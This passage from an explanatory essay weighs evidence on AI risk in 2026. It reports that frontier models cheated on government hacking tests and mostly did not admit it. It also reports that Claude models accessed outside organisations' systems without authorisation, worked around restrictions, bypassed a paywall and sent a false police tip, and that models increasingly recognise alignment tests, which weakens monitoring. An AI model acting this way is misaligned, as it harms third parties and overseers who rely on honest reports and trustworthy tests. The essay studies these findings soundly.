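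Other companies' models also misbehave. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports on hacking tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave to five frontier models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it. In another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It invented identities to pressure a real programmer, though AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

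Anthropic has also disclosed incidents from its own testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It came across the fourth in August while collecting records to share with METR, then searched a broader set of 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have missed the fourth case if it had not been preparing to share records with an outside organisation.

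Anthropic emphasises that Claude kept to its assigned exercises, never hid what it had done and sometimes tried to stop. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. But when researchers edited one of the records to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked the target, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

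Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), makes the reassurance about ordinary use less convincing. It disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude got past a paywall to collect vote totals from Georgia during an internal statistics project, not a hacking exercise. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal, which seems fair. They are evidence that models ignore limits in everyday work, but not that this causes serious damage.

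### Models that suspect a test

The newest results are more encouraging. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In Anthropic's deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or passwords from outside the permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

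That is a large improvement, but Anthropic ran the tests on its own product and chose the rating. Outside checks of such ratings have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August rating for METR, but they had only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it did not remove anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, may be more common than the company believes.

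AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI has also noticed its own models detecting tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

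A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a good score is weaker evidence of safety, though a bad score is still evidence of a problem. Suspicion does not prove that the model is changing its behaviour for the test. Researchers could check by comparing its behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not, but if it suspects one 96 per cent of the time, they have very few cases without suspicion to compare.

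A model can also make the opposite mistake and attack a real system because it thinks its environment isn't real, as Claude may have done in Anthropic's four incidents. Developers therefore need models that behave well even when they believe nothing is at stake, because more realistic tests alone won't solve the problem.

These findings support what anonymous insiders told Axios about how hard it is to check the newest models, and AISI has no AI product to sell. But AISI is fallible, and it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test that went wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October, AISI could resume most of its work.

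### Faster AI research

In September, Amodei wrote that AI systems were drastically speeding up the development of their successors. Between August and October, METR staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees to check whether this was happening there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

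The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

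Outsiders cannot check the whole argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's. METR accepted no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, which METR disclosed, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

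Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) argues that Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was accelerating research, the opposite of what would be expected if the company were exaggerating its technology's power. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic had a reason to stay below 2, since a doubling of the pace is roughly the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might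 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had good reason to prefer benchmark scores to researchers' impressions. In an earlier randomised trial, described in a progress report by METR (2025), experienced programmers thought AI tools were making them faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with them. The tools dated from early 2025, and programmers using AI have probably become faster since. METR has struggled to measure the change because many programmers now refuse to do the comparison tasks without AI.

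Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted material, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, then methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery depends on the square root of the amount of labour:

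pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

If computing for experiments stays the same, making research two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is consistent with these figures, but METR's trial of programmers is a reason not to put much weight on such reports. The result also depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

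The assessment is one of the few cases in which outsiders have tested insiders' alarm and largely confirmed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that people in the companies had been reporting this speed-up for months, while well-informed outsiders expected a much smaller one. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the insiders were right about the speed of their own research, which they could observe every day. Faster research leaves less time to find and fix a dangerous fault, but it does not make such a fault more likely to exist.

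The speed may also become harder to measure, as METR's own capability testers warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological misuse is more mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

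This result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, because the trial measured what people managed to do rather than a model's knowledge. But the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might need less help with laboratory technique and make more use of a model's knowledge.

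AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. According to a summary by techUK, a trade association, it found that the systems' knowledge of biology and chemistry goes well beyond PhD level and that agents are increasingly useful for designing biological materials. These findings do not contradict the trial, since someone can have excellent written advice and still fail to carry out an experiment correctly.

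Anthropic expressed more concern about later models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treats that model as having reached its lower threshold for concern, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic was judging its own models, and Hong's trial cannot confirm or refute its judgements because the participants used models more than a year older.

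### Extinction

No experiment can measure the chance that AI kills everyone, so the developers' fears can only be compared with other people's opinions. The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace and colleagues (2024). They contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied in the autumn of 2023, a response rate of about 15 per cent. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent.

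The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, has compared specialists with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well at predicting events over months or a few years. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters made predictions, exchanged arguments and then revised their figures. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them spend about eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed.

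| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Other researchers in the same survey | The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
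| The worried group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% after discussion |
| The sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% after discussion |

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade is at least 26 times what the superforecasters gave for the rest of the century. It is closer to the researchers' answers, but they were considering a broader outcome over a longer period, so he is still much more pessimistic than the typical researcher was in 2023. Some of the researchers may have changed their minds since the incidents of 2026.

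The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. Permanent disempowerment is milder than extinction, and a question with no deadline allows more time for either. Wording also affected the answers inconsistently. The second group of researchers gave a higher figure than the first, although they were judging a special case of the same outcome. People with settled views should not rate a special case as more likely than the general one, so the difference suggests that many were guessing.

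The groups also consist of different kinds of people. Someone who finds AI risk interesting is more likely to answer a survey about it, and 85 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not respond. The tournament's organisers found many of their specialists through organisations that work on existential risk, whose staff would naturally worry more than average. Superforecasters became good at their work by asking how often similar things have happened before, which works well for elections but may underestimate the risk from a technology with no precedent.

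Superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the tournament's AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, which is a reason to trust them more about what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions in 2025, the more accurate participants did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk.

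The 2023 discussions hardly changed anyone's estimate. The worried group started at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. But when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe and lasting harm to humanity as well as extinction, the worried group's median was about 40 per cent and the sceptics' about 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might cause a disaster.

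The two groups found one question whose answer would bring their views slightly closer together: whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July attack did not show this, because the models never left OpenAI's computers, but it came closer than many sceptics would have expected by 2026.

### AI as a normal technology

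The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think such probabilities are useless for making policy. They argued in 2024 that forecasters have neither a record of similar events to count nor a tested theory for calculating the odds, so a precise figure only makes a guess look exact. Estimates that still ranged from 0.12 to 20 per cent after weeks of discussion are good evidence for that view.

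Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) makes the most complete case against the developers' fears. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. They expect hospitals, banks and courts to adopt AI slowly too, since mistakes there are expensive and often illegal.

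Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do great damage only if it has access to something important. People can restrict that access without solving alignment by giving a system only the permissions it needs, monitoring and auditing it, and building in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stories in which a misaligned system causes a global catastrophe usually assume that someone gave it enormous power before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and attacks, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies.

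In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Eli Lifland and other forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, they accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. They also accepted that AI would stop being a normal technology if somebody built and deployed a system that could do practically everything a person can. Both sides wanted governments to watch for a secret explosion of AI research inside a company. They still disagreed, mainly about how likely these developments are and how soon they might happen.

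The incidents of 2026 fit part of the theory well. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of access and monitoring, and AISI's tighter internet controls are the kind of remedy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But their argument relies on organisations applying such remedies before disaster forces them to, and OpenAI did not contain its own agents even though it had every reason to know better. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

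METR's assessment of Anthropic is a harder test for the theory. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works. The constraints that slow adoption in hospitals and courts hardly apply there. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the index measures tasks with clear answers, and that METR itself is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work. Their account is convincing about how slowly AI will change most of the economy, but much less convincing as a reason to think that nothing dangerous can happen first inside the companies that build it.

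| Danger feared | Independent evidence | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside their limits | Confirmed by Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI and by AISI's own tests | Whether such behaviour will lead to severe harm |
| Safety tests stop being reliable | AISI found that a new model suspected an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases | How differently models behave when they do not suspect a test |
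| AI speeds up AI research | METR estimates about twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, with much of its evidence redacted | Whether the pace will keep rising, and whether safety work can keep up |
| AI helps people make biological weapons | Hong and colleagues found no significant help for novices from mid-2025 models; AISI found expert-level knowledge | How much newer models would help, especially people with training |
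| AI causes human extinction | No direct evidence; median estimates range from 0.12 to 20 per cent | Nearly everything, including how a superintelligence would behave and whether people could stop it |
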